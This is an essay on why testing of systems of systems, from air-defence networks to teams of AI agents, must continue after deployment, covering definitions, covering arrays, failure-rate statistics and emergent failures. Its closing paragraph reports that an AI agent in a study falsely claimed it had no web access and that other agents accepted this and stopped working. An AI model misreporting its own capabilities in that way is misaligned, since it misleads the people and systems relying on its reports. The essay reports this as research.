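# Continuous Test and Evaluation of Systems of Systems: Why It Cannot End at Deployment

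## Systems of systems and the usual place of testing

A system of systems is a working whole made of systems that are useful on their own, have separate managers, and change on their own schedules. The Internet is one. An air-defence network can be another. Its radars, missile batteries and fighter aircraft, sometimes from different armed services, share one picture of the sky. Engineers call the members constituent systems.

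The maker of an ordinary product tests it, someone reviews the results and decides whether to release it, and after release testing mostly stops. This works when one organisation controls the product and can describe it completely at any given time. A system of systems may have no such organisation. Since about 2010, a number of test engineers, mostly American and mostly working for the military, have argued that testing a system of systems must continue for as long as people use it. Their argument depends on the independence of the constituent systems, so it is important to distinguish assemblies whose parts are really independent from those that are merely large.

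### What counts as a system of systems

Most later definitions of a system of systems go back to Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998). Maier observed that the phrase, read literally, excludes nothing, since even a personal computer consists of a disk drive, a monitor and a processor, each of which is a system. He therefore required two kinds of independence. Operational independence means that the constituents can still do useful work for their own customers if somebody takes the whole apart. Managerial independence means that separate organisations acquire the constituents and keep running them at least partly for their own purposes while they belong to the whole.

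Engineers usually add three more features. The first is evolutionary development, in which functions and constituents are added and removed and the system is never finished. The second is emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between the constituents and does not appear when they run alone. The third is geographic spread. Sources disagree on how much weight these three carry. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in the systems engineers' online reference work, credits all five features to Maier but treats only the two kinds of independence as decisive. Honour (2013), in *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems*, looks for significant amounts of all five, and Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo (2024), in *Looking back and forward*, require all five.

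Maier rejected geographic spread as a criterion for a system of systems. An air-defence system on a single ship can qualify if its parts answer to independent commands, while one that covers hundreds of square miles does not if a single authority buys and commands everything. His narrow definition is more useful for testing because separate management determines whether anyone can keep the parts unchanged long enough to test them together, whereas distance affects how they exchange data.

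Maier also sorted systems of systems into three kinds by the strength of central control. Later writers added a fourth, "acknowledged," between his directed and collaborative kinds.

| Kind | Who sets the purpose | What the centre can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central owner | Make the constituents serve the whole, though they can still work alone | Most air-defence networks |
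| Acknowledged | A designated manager with some resources | Negotiate changes with owners who keep their own goals and budgets | US Ballistic Missile Defense System |
| Collaborative | The members, by agreement | Publish standards, which the main members enforce by refusing service | The Internet |
| Virtual | Nobody | Very little; the whole depends on each member's own reasons to cooperate | The World Wide Web, national economies |

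Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, points out that "virtual" now suggests something made of software, and would rather classify systems by governance (who sets the goals and limits) than by day-to-day management. A system can also change type. The Internet began as a directed system under a US defence research agency and became collaborative over time. Maier considers it a serious mistake to treat a collaborative system as a directed one, because people then count on cooperation that does not reliably come. A test plan can fail in the same way if it assumes that every owner will bring the right version to the range on the right day.

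An airliner is not a system of systems, however complicated it is. Many firms make its parts, but an engine or a flight computer does nothing for a customer once it is removed, and one manufacturer decides which parts go in. Maier excludes guided missiles for the same reason. The airliner's manufacturer can therefore fix a configuration (which parts, in which versions, connected how) and test it. In shared airspace, the same aircraft becomes a constituent of a system of systems. Even there, independence comes in degrees. SEBoK describes air traffic management as a stable system of systems that goes through formal requalification when it has to change.

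Whether an air-defence network is a system of systems depends on who owns it. When separate programme offices buy the radars and the missiles, and separate units operate them, it is a system of systems, and during a battle it can fall back to looser arrangements, down to a lone gunner with binoculars. If a single body bought and ran everything, and removed every duplicate capability that let a battery fight alone, the network would be one large system. Maier places the International Space Station between the two. Different national agencies build its modules, but most modules can do little alone, and one Russian component keeps the rest in orbit. He thinks this in-between position is one source of the station's problems.

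The hardest of the three cases is a set of AI agents from different makers, where an agent is a program that carries out tasks by using other software. The nearest worked example is a fleet of autonomous drones that Cavalcante and colleagues imagine several city councils lending to a flood watch. Each council assigns missions to its own drones, buys new ones and retires old ones, and the group that forms over the flood zone has no fixed membership. Agents from different makers fit the same description. Each agent serves its own customer, its maker can update it at any time, and the agents exchange only information. Such a set is a virtual system of systems, or a collaborative one if the makers have agreed on a common protocol. A thousand agents that one company builds and runs for one job are closer to the airliner. If that company rents the underlying models from someone else, it controls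 the assembly but not the model updates, and its position starts to resemble the space station's.

### Testing, evaluation and the decision to deploy

Military writers usually abbreviate "test and evaluation" to "T&E", but the distinction between the two is useful. Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. Someone else decides whether to deploy the system, which military sources call fielding, and must weigh the harm of releasing a bad system against the harm of withholding one that people badly need.

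In *Operational Testing*, Kometer, Burkhart and colleagues use statistical decision theory to describe the relation between the three. A system has a true worth θ, its "state of nature", which nobody observes directly. A test gives observations X, and a decision rule δ turns them into one of four recommendations: deploy the system as it is, deploy it after repairs, keep developing it, or stop. Each combination of true state and recommendation has a loss L, and the risk of the rule in a given state is the expected loss, R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(X))]. Testers can err by failing a good system or by passing a bad one.

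Nobody writes this loss function out in practice, and Kometer and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever have the data to do so, but the scheme still shows where the trouble with systems of systems lies. In their example, a gateway passes messages between military networks. Its specification requires it to forward certain message formats, but its worth depends on whether commanders who have it act faster and better. The gateway can pass every test against the specification and still deserve rejection, because it may only send more information to commanders who already have too much. The test data are sound in that case, but the criterion was set for the gateway alone, while the loss falls on the whole system of systems.

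### The usual sequence and its owners

*Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Collins and Senechal, 2023) describes a largely serial process in the American military. The contractor tests first, and developmental testing follows. Both check mainly whether the system meets its written requirements. Operational testing comes late, before acceptance, and examines whether the system is effective and suitable for real missions. The Defense Acquisition University's guide for large programmes, *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, puts operational testing before the decision on full-rate production, which is followed by deployment and upkeep.

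The Air Force learned the value of operational testing from failures in the field. In March 1968 it sent six new F-111A aircraft to Thailand for combat and lost three in less than two months because their horizontal stabilisers malfunctioned. Kometer and colleagues describe these losses as one consequence of a period when nearly all government testing was developmental. In 1974 the Air Force opened a test centre independent of the commands that developed, bought and used its largest systems.

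A system's developers and its programme office control the developmental tests. Under the US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction in force, operational test agencies run the operational tests. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing for selected programmes, and a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation monitors operational tests that others run and reports on them independently. The milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme goes ahead, takes these reports into account.

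Often, nobody is responsible for testing a system of systems as a whole. Writing in 2011, Kometer and colleagues found that no organisation was responsible for testing systems of systems that span several command posts, sensors and weapons, and that such tests therefore had no funding, since each programme office paid only for tests of its own requirements. Honour is a little more cautious, writing that there "may or may not be a test owner" at that level. Much depends on the kind of system of systems, since a directed one has a central manager who could order such a test and a virtual one does not.

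Even a manager with a budget meets obstacles. *Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation Challenges* (Dahmann, Rebovich and colleagues, 2010) describes them for acknowledged systems of systems. Owners write requirements for their own constituent systems and test against those. They deploy when their own results are good, and they do not like to hold back a system that has passed its own test because a test of the whole has revealed a problem. The whole may never have a deployment date. Constituents go into use one by one, and the new capability exists once enough of them are in place. There may therefore be no deployment decision for the usual test sequence to lead up to.

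There are exceptions. According to Dahmann and colleagues, the managers of the Ballistic Missile Defense System add tests of the whole to test events that the constituents have already scheduled. The 2024 DoD instruction covers missile defence by name, and requires operational testers to surround any system under test with representative supporting systems and joint forces. This narrows the gap considerably, but the test is still of one system. The supporting systems are in whatever versions exist at the time, so a pass is little evidence that the system will work with next year's versions.

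### The call for testing without an end

*Test and Evaluation Issues for Systems of Systems* (Wilson, Wissink and colleagues, 2010) recalls that in 2009 committees of NDIA, the American defence industry's association, listed the problems that most worried their members, and testing came top. One of their questions was what to do if every constituent met its specification but nobody could verify the expected change in the whole. A joint workshop on 17 August 2010 produced a partial answer, in which NDIA members described the testing of systems of systems as a "continuous improvement process" that tells users what the whole can and cannot do and sends findings back to the engineers. Dahmann and colleagues (2010) likewise called the assessment of the whole an ongoing activity that goes beyond checking any particular change.

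In 2013 Honour went further and proposed instrumenting the whole system of systems while it operates, so that real events serve as tests, and staging events where real ones do not occur. He cited the US Army's Future Combat Systems as a warning against the older approach. Its managers tried to derive firm requirements for every part from the top down. Over six years of work, the planned date of first deployment slipped by seven years, and the department cancelled the programme. However, a programme of that size can fail for many reasons.

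People who tested unmanned vehicles were reaching similar conclusions. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010) reports on a workshop at Fort Hood, Texas, in August 2009, where military testers listed undesirable emergent behaviour among their challenges. They also wanted to stay involved after a test to find out what had caused the results. In *The System Engineering and Test (TSET) Approach for Unprecedented Systems*, Weiss, Roberts and Cross objected that test procedures grew out of a style of procurement that starts from fixed requirements, which nobody has the experience to set for a system without predecessors. DTE&A, the Pentagon's office for developmental test, evaluation and assessments, sponsored a first workshop in 2015 to identify the challenges of testing autonomous systems, and others in 2019 and 2022 to gather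 lessons and best practices.

Christopher Collins was the head of that office when he and Kenneth Senechal, of Naval Air Systems Command, proposed "test and evaluation as a continuum" in 2023. Under their plan, testing would inform decisions from the first analysis of a mission through to operation and upkeep. The plan would need test environments that mix real and simulated elements, shared digital models of the systems, and staff who can work with both. Most of the detail, however, concerns earlier testing. They want systems tested in realistic missions during design, so that testers stop finding serious faults just before deployment, when programmes have no time or money left to repair them. They write much less about testing after deployment, and connect it chiefly with software and AI that keep changing in use.

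So there is less agreement here than the common vocabulary suggests. The systems-of-systems engineers wanted continued testing because separate owners make changes on separate dates. The people concerned with unmanned and unprecedented systems had little experience to draw on, which made a fixed sequence of tests hard to defend, and Collins and Senechal were mostly worried about late discoveries and fast-moving adversaries. Nor did any of them compare systems of systems that kept testing with others that stopped. They argued from practice, and the case they made between them depends on four premises, each of which someone could reasonably doubt:

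1. Tests before deployment cannot cover enough of what the whole may do.
2. Tests of the parts do not add up to a test of the whole.
3. Test evidence expires as the constituents and their surroundings change.
4. Forensic analysis, the reconstruction of an event after it has happened, does not fill the gap.
5. Therefore testing must continue in operation.

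## How much can be tested before deployment

The premise that tests before deployment cannot cover enough of what a system of systems may do rests on two separate limits. The system has more configurations than anyone can try, and its most serious failures may be too rare to appear in a test of any practical length. Testers can solve much of the configuration problem by choosing a small number of configurations well. The rarity problem is harder to solve because rarer failures take more testing to observe, and it gets worse when nobody knows in advance the conditions in which people will use the system.

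### Counting the configurations

Suppose an air-defence network has eight constituents, each of which exists in four versions because its owner upgrades some units before others. Any version of one constituent can occur with any version of the others, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 configurations. A team that assembled and tested one a day would need 179 years. If any constituent may also be absent, each has five possible states and the total rises to 5⁸ = 390,625. The eight constituents also form 28 pairs, and if each pair may or may not have a working data link, there are 2²⁸ (about 268 million) patterns of links for every set of versions. Many of these configurations would never occur in practice, but with eight owners upgrading on eight different schedules, it is hard to say beforehand which ones to leave out.

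Combinatorial interaction testing makes the number manageable by changing the goal. The tester no longer tries every configuration, and only makes sure that every combination of two versions (or three, or four) occurs somewhere in the set of tests. A smaller case shows how this works. Take a radar, a missile battery and an aircraft, each in an old or a new version, which gives eight configurations. The tester lists the constituents and their versions, decides how many versions at a time must meet, and builds a table in which any two columns contain all four combinations of old and new. Four tests are enough:

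| Test | Radar | Missile battery | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Old |
| 2 | Old | New | New |
| 3 | New | Old | New |
| 4 | New | New | Old |

These tests will trigger any fault caused by combining two particular versions, though someone still has to notice it. If only test 3 fails, any of its three pairs may be the cause, and the tester needs a few more tests to find out which. No test includes all three new versions together, which may well be the configuration that everybody intends to deploy. The tester can rearrange the table to include it, but only by leaving out another combination.

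Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. In the network of eight, each of the 28 pairs of constituents can meet in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, which makes 448 pairs of versions. There are 56 sets of three constituents, and each can meet in 64 ways, which makes 3,584 triples. One test of the whole network tries 28 pairs of versions at once, so 448 ÷ 28 = 16 tests would cover them all if no pair ever occurred twice. Some repetition is unavoidable, and nobody knows the exact minimum for most sizes of array. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, compiled the smallest arrays then known, together with lower bounds that no array can beat. Their figures for eight constituents in four versions are these:

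| Versions that must meet | Combinations to cover | Lower bound on tests | Smallest set of tests known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 448 | 19 | 22 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 76 | 88 |
| 4 | 17,920 | 304 | 508 |
| 5 | 57,344 | 1,028 | 2,044 |
| 6 | 114,688 | 4,112 | 7,225 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

Twenty-two tests cover every pair. Two more constituents would multiply the configurations by 16, to more than a million, but the smallest known set of tests for all pairs would grow only from 22 to 24. However, the 22 tests miss most triples. Each test contains 56 triples, so all 22 together contain at most 1,232, and at least 2,352 of the 3,584 triples never occur.

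### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether testing all pairs, triples or sets of four settings is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) collects the available evidence. In an earlier study of recalled medical devices, 109 recalls had enough information to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of those flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In bug reports on the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. The paper adds 329 error reports from a large distributed data system at NASA, where a handful of conditions was again enough to explain the failures.

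If every failure depends on a combination of four or fewer versions, the 508 tests in the table would reveal every failure that all 65,536 would. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn worked, cites several studies in which tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. It adds that this result is not guaranteed.

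Whether the pattern carries over to systems of systems is less clear. The programs in these studies mostly had a single developer, and the conditions were mostly inputs and settings, whereas in the air-defence example the conditions are versions built by separate organisations. In an older study that Kuhn and colleagues review, tests of all pairs in a NASA spacecraft's planning software found over 80% of two kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults in the engine and the interfaces. This gives some reason for worry, because interfaces are where independently built systems most often come together for the first time. The medical figure may also overstate how well the method works, since the investigators could count conditions in fewer than a third of the 342 recalls, and simple failures are probably easier to describe.

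A covering array contains only the conditions that somebody thought to list. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because it flew with a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4. Although this single condition caused the loss, a covering array would have caught it only if the tester had listed the higher velocity. These arrays also leave out order and timing, which is a large gap in an air-defence network, where messages from eight sources arrive in no fixed order. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft deadlocked after a complicated series of events, and Kuhn and colleagues accept that their approach may work less well for real-time software and for faults that depend on sequences. In a tutorial on the method, SBA Research (2019) lists timing among the remaining problems and suggests that testing and use remove the simple faults, leaving those that are harder to trigger. The evidence for that is mixed,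 since Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in medical devices already on sale were easier to trigger than those in software under development.

Getting the versions together is also a practical problem. A computer program can run 508 tests in an evening, but a military range testing one configuration a day would need seventeen months. Throughout that time, each of the eight owners would have to keep four versions available and unchanged. Each configuration also has to work under many conditions of load, terrain and weather. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that a single device with 20 inputs of ten values each needs about 20,000 tests to cover all four-way combinations of inputs, and a tester would in principle repeat those for each configuration.

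### How long a clean record must be

A covering array can show that no two versions are incompatible under the test conditions, but testers need statistics to estimate how often the network will fail in use.

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, the upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

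(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure, but about 13% after 22. A short series of tests, however well chosen, is therefore poor evidence about failure rates.

Under the rule, showing that a system fails no more than once per million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years of continuous running. If one failure occurs, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the tester needs 4.7 million hours. Makers of cars or flight computers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once, but a system of systems, such as a national air-defence network, usually exists only once.

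The best-known use of this reasoning concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, examined how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The study put the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about it. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years. The engineering news site GlobalSpec quoted Paddock at the time as saying that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, a record of that length could not have ruled out a death rate about 200 times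 the human one.

Even a safe fleet could fail such a test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of finishing with none. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would pass about three times in four. A developer who wants to allow for some deaths, or to show that its cars are safer than human drivers, needs even more miles. Kalra and Paddock's highest estimates run to hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

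Software engineers had run into the same problem more than twenty years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, or an average of one failure every 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

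They also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the curve. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. According to the fitted curve, the program would reach the required rate once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But each later bug on the curve causes failures less often, so finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

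Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If the tester begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a million hours without a failure, the chance of another million is one half. Confidence keeps growing with each such hour, before or after deployment, but only in proportion to the time already observed. Much greater confidence must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

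### Whether the tests resemble use

The failure probability p is an average over the conditions of use, though all these calculations treat it as a fixed number. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of real use, and the system fails under it with probability fᵢ, then p = Σ wᵢfᵢ. Tests measure the same average only if each condition has the same share in the tests as in use. Strigini made this point about the RAND estimate in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), saying that the inference holds if neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

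An adversary deliberately changes how often each operating condition occurs. Suppose that an air-defence network fails half the time when someone jams its data links, and that jamming occurs in one test in a thousand. The average failure rate is 0.05%. A series of 1,000 tests has a 61% chance of producing no failures, in which case the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound is correct as long as jamming remains that rare. An enemy who discovers the weakness will jam every time, and half of all engagements will fail.

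*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that the right shares are probably unknown for autonomous systems even without an enemy. Such a system combines its current inputs with what it has in memory, builds a picture of its surroundings, and works out possible actions instead of choosing from a list. There are too many combinations to test, and the system responds too irregularly to small changes for testers to infer its behavior between tested cases. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise warns of "unknown performance in untested scenarios" wherever a system has components whose inner workings testers cannot inspect.

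*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) states that testers have never needed a list of every possible behaviour, but they do need some boundary around it so that a sample can represent the whole. AI agents weaken that boundary because they choose for themselves which sources to consult and which tools to use, and so partly create the conditions under which they work.

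Testers often respond by deliberately choosing hard cases, and Sparrow and colleagues recommend searching for trouble spots instead of sampling. This is a sensible way to find faults, and finding none after a determined search is encouraging. But testers can't use the rule of three, or any other method, to turn that result into a failure rate, because the mix of cases in the test reflects their suspicions.

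### What simulation and proof can recover

Simulation weakens both limits considerably because it can run many trials quickly. A hundred computers, each simulating the air-defence network at a thousand times real speed, would get through 3 million simulated hours in 30 hours. If one simulated engagement took a minute of computing, they would try all 65,536 configurations in eleven hours.

Butler and Finelli also considered faster testing. They calculated that a system with only one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million, but they doubted that real-time systems could gain in this way, partly because someone has to check whether each answer is right. Computing has since become far cheaper. Ten thousand processors, each running at a thousand times real speed, would reduce the 1.14 million years to about six weeks, though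 someone would still have to check the answers.

However, such a run bounds only the failure rate of the simulated network. The result carries over to the real network only if the simulated one fails when the real one would and the simulation presents conditions in the same proportions as real use. Running more trials does not correct the proportions, so a billion simulated engagements without jamming provide no evidence about how the network performs under jamming.

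Formal proof does not rely on sampling. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system's possible states and the steps between them, and specifies a property that should always hold, for example that two constituents never wait for each other forever. The engineer then proves that no sequence of steps in the model can violate the property. If the proof covers every version that obeys a common message protocol, it holds for all 65,536 configurations and for every order of messages, including the sequences that covering arrays miss. Within the model, it rules out even rare violations.

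These conditions are hard to meet, though. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed with it in mind, and a system of systems may have no common designer. Each owner would have to show that every version of its system, including each new one, obeys the protocol. Even if proofs took no effort, someone would still have to specify how the radar, the weather and the enemy behave, and what counts as acceptable behaviour. For example, a proof that Kometer and colleagues' gateway meets its specification would not show that the gateway helps commanders.

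Armed forces already accept some claims about rare failures without testing for them. Sparrow and colleagues point out that they deploy weapons containing explosives after analysis, rather than testing, has put the probability of a catastrophic accident below one in a million or one in ten million. Presumably this works because engineers understand the few ways such a device can go off. Sparrow and colleagues also think ordinary testing is adequate for simple automation such as anti-lock brakes, which acts on a few sensors and fixed thresholds. They expect difficulties to begin when a machine combines many sensors, builds its own model of the world and shares decisions with people, because then nobody can list in advance the ways it might go wrong.

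## Why tests of the parts do not add up to a test of the whole

The air-defence network has eight constituents with four versions each, which makes 32 versions to test but 65,536 possible configurations. Each owner could test its own versions before deployment, and those 32 test programmes would be enough if testing a version on its own showed how it would behave in every configuration. It does not show this when behaviour comes from interactions between constituents. Engineers call such behaviour emergent, though the term covers several kinds of behaviour with different consequences for testing.

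### Emergence and its kinds

No test of a constituent alone will show emergent behaviour, which can be weak or strong. In weak emergence, the behaviour could in principle be derived from a complete description of the parts and their connections, but in practice one has to run the whole system or a simulation of it. In strong emergence, even a complete description of the parts would not be enough. Philosophers often connect strong emergence with "downward causation", in which the whole affects its parts, as a flock does when each bird responds to its neighbours.

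Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, suspects that strong emergence is "more glitter than substance". Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until the model of a driver includes the fact that faster cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake. On his view, a behaviour counts as emergent only until a better theory explains it. The case for testing the whole holds whether or not he is right, because even weakly emergent behaviour cannot be worked out without running the system.

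Emergent behaviour differs from an ordinary interface fault, although both appear only when constituents interact. Suppose a radar sends distances in kilometres and a missile battery reads them as nautical miles. The two owners can find the mistake by comparing documents or exchanging one message, and correcting either side removes it. In the emergent case, both systems interpret every message the same way and follow their specifications.

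Adding more of the same parts can change how a system behaves. In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos*, Byrnes and Olson give the example of four ants that wander about a terrarium with little interaction, while 40 or 400 begin to organise themselves. The two US Air Force officers want weapons that exploit this effect, built from many simple devices, none programmed with an overall plan. Testers could see how such a weapon performs only by running enough devices together, so a trial with four would be poor evidence about four hundred.

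Rushby is more concerned with unwanted emergence, and describes two ways a system can fail even though engineers have verified everything they set out to verify. They may miss a requirement, perhaps because it has no meaning at the level of the parts. For example, a car should avoid collisions, but "collision" appears nowhere in the specification of a brake. They may also miss an interaction. They verify that A and B together have property P, and that A and C together have property Q, yet P fails when all three run together. For instance, a battery and a radar may never lose a track between them, and the battery and an aircraft may always identify each other, so tests of both pairs pass. But if the aircraft's identification set breaks down and floods the shared channel with replies, the radar's updates arrive late and the battery loses the track.

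### Two booksellers

In the spring of 2011, two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices for some days and worked out how they were set. The first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, while the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper, and that the second had no copy and would have to buy one from the first if an order came in.

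Both rules are reasonable. Against a competitor who charges a fixed $100, the first program holds its price at $99.83 and the second at $127.06. Each program also holds a steady price against any other fixed price, so both pass every test of this kind. A recording of real market prices would not expose the problem either, because recorded prices do not react to the program's own.

Now let the two programs respond to each other. If the second seller's price is P, one full cycle changes it to

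P × 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684 P

and n cycles change it to 1.2684ⁿ × P. A price that starts at $100 passes $1,000 after 10 cycles and $1 million after 39. After 52 it is about $23.4 million, close to the peak of $23.7 million that Eisen recorded before somebody intervened.

Neither multiplier is wrong by itself. The fault lies in their product, which neither seller set alone. Prices grow exponentially if the product is above 1 and shrink if it is below. Two copies of the first program would fail in the opposite way, multiplying the price by 0.9966 each cycle and halving it about every 204 cycles.

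This is a very mild case of weak emergence, because anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the result with one multiplication. Each seller knew only its own rule, so the sellers had to run the programs to discover the result. Separate ownership can therefore make the behaviour of a system of systems emergent in practice, even when the mathematics is trivial.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

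In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, did well at its assigned job of stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three crew members (dates from The Register, 2004). The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile homing in on its radar. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery by mistake.

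The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly. The links between Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and naval air defences were too weak to give everyone a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". It also found that Patriot operation was largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were some 41,000 friendly sorties and only nine missile engagements. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

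Not all of this is emergence. The identification system had a known fault of its own. It had already done badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The automation is a better example of emergence, since quick automatic firing is useful when most fast objects are enemy missiles but dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Whether it was safe depended on the other constituents: how many aircraft flew, how well they identified themselves, and whether anyone could warn the battery in time.

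The number of encounters mattered too. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 sorties, the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, the two shootdowns represent one error per million observations. At that rate, testers would have needed about three million observations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. In its public summary, the board compares the war with the kinds of attack that suited the Patriot's operating methods, not with earlier tests. Still, no ordinary range trial of one battery could have reproduced this density of batteries and aircraft. The board also warned that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

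### What existing test methods assume

The Patriot exchanged messages in fixed formats, but AI agents often exchange ordinary language. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined how this affects established testing methods. They collected 240 documented test practices, covering eight aspects of a system, such as robustness and security, and three stages of its life. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They also interviewed a dozen specialists.

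The review identifies eight assumptions behind the test methods. Three are that testers can bound the system's behaviour, specify its inputs in advance, and list everything it will connect to. Three more are that repeated trials give similar results, that old results stay valid until someone declares a change, and that the system's objective stays fixed. The last two are that the tested behaviour of components reliably predicts the behaviour of the whole, and that a human operator can supervise the system. The review concludes that AI agents weaken all eight, but it infers this from descriptions of the methods and the agents, without tests to confirm it. The public documents it draws on, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, may also leave out what testers do in practice.

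Reasoning from parts to whole needs two things, according to the review. A component must behave much as it did when tested alone, and testers must know how the components will interact. In conventional engineering the interface between two components is a specification that exists before either is built. Between two agents it is whatever the first one writes and however the second interprets it. The review describes four ways in which composition then fails:

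- The assembly behaves in a way that nobody can trace to any one component.
- Outputs that are valid separately contradict each other when combined. A supply plan, a strike plan and a reconnaissance plan may each be sound but assume different positions for the same forces.
- An error travels from agent to agent and gains authority each time one of them repeats it.
- The way the components are connected changes the results as much as the components do.

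### Measurements on teams of AI agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about these failures. It analyses 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, the software developers use to assemble agents into teams. It sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Roughly a third of the failures were misalignment between agents. Many of the others came from instructions and roles that a developer could improve without any theory of emergence. Each team also had a single developer, which makes it more like the airliner than a system of systems, and all the teams ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

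Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MASEval*, tested the fourth failure, the effect of how components are connected. They built the same agent designs in three frameworks, ran each with three models of similar price, and measured performance on six kinds of task. Changing the model moved the score by 14.2 percentage points on average, and changing the framework moved it by 12.4. The results for travel planning, given here as the percentage of goals achieved, show why separate rankings of models and frameworks do not help much:

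| Model | smolagents | LangGraph | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.0 | 85.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 60.8 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 68.3 | 59.5 |

Each model does best in a different framework. Moving from smolagents to LlamaIndex raises GPT-5-mini's score by 11.2 points and lowers Haiku's by 30.9. Emde and colleagues traced one weak result to the combination of GPT-5-mini and smolagents. Smolagents requires a tool call at every step, and GPT-5-mini misread the error message that appeared once it had used up its five questions to the user. It repeated the same call up to 23 times. The other models did not do this in smolagents, and GPT-5-mini did not do it in the other frameworks.

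The closest evidence on agents with separate owners comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own documents, credentials and instructions. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent said it had no web access because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. When an agent made a false report like this, the rest of the team accepted it and stopped trying.

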